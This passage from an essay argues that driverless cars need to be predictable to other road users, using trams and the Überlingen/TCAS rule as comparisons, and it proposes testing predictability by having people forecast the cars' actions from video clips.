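People can predict many things that don't reason as they do. They know, for example, that a tram will stay on its rails. A car that always signalled early, braked gently when it could and left the same gap would be easier to predict than many human drivers. After the Überlingen collision, the rule that pilots must follow TCAS left less to their judgment, which made it easier for each crew to anticipate how the other aircraft would respond.

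Regular behaviour helps only people who have had a chance to learn it. A visitor may never have seen a driverless car, and even residents won't know what one does when a police officer waves traffic onto the pavement. They can only assume it will do what a sensible driver would. In such cases the car needs to act much as people would, but learned systems match people least reliably in unfamiliar situations. A car that acted for the same reasons as people would probably match them more often, which gives the process claim some indirect support.

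Even so, other road users need to be able to anticipate what a car will do. Engineers could test this by showing people video clips that stop just before a car acts and asking what it will do next. If people predicted the driverless car's actions as accurately as those of human drivers, including in strange situations, that would resolve the safety concern about predictability, however the car reached its decisions.
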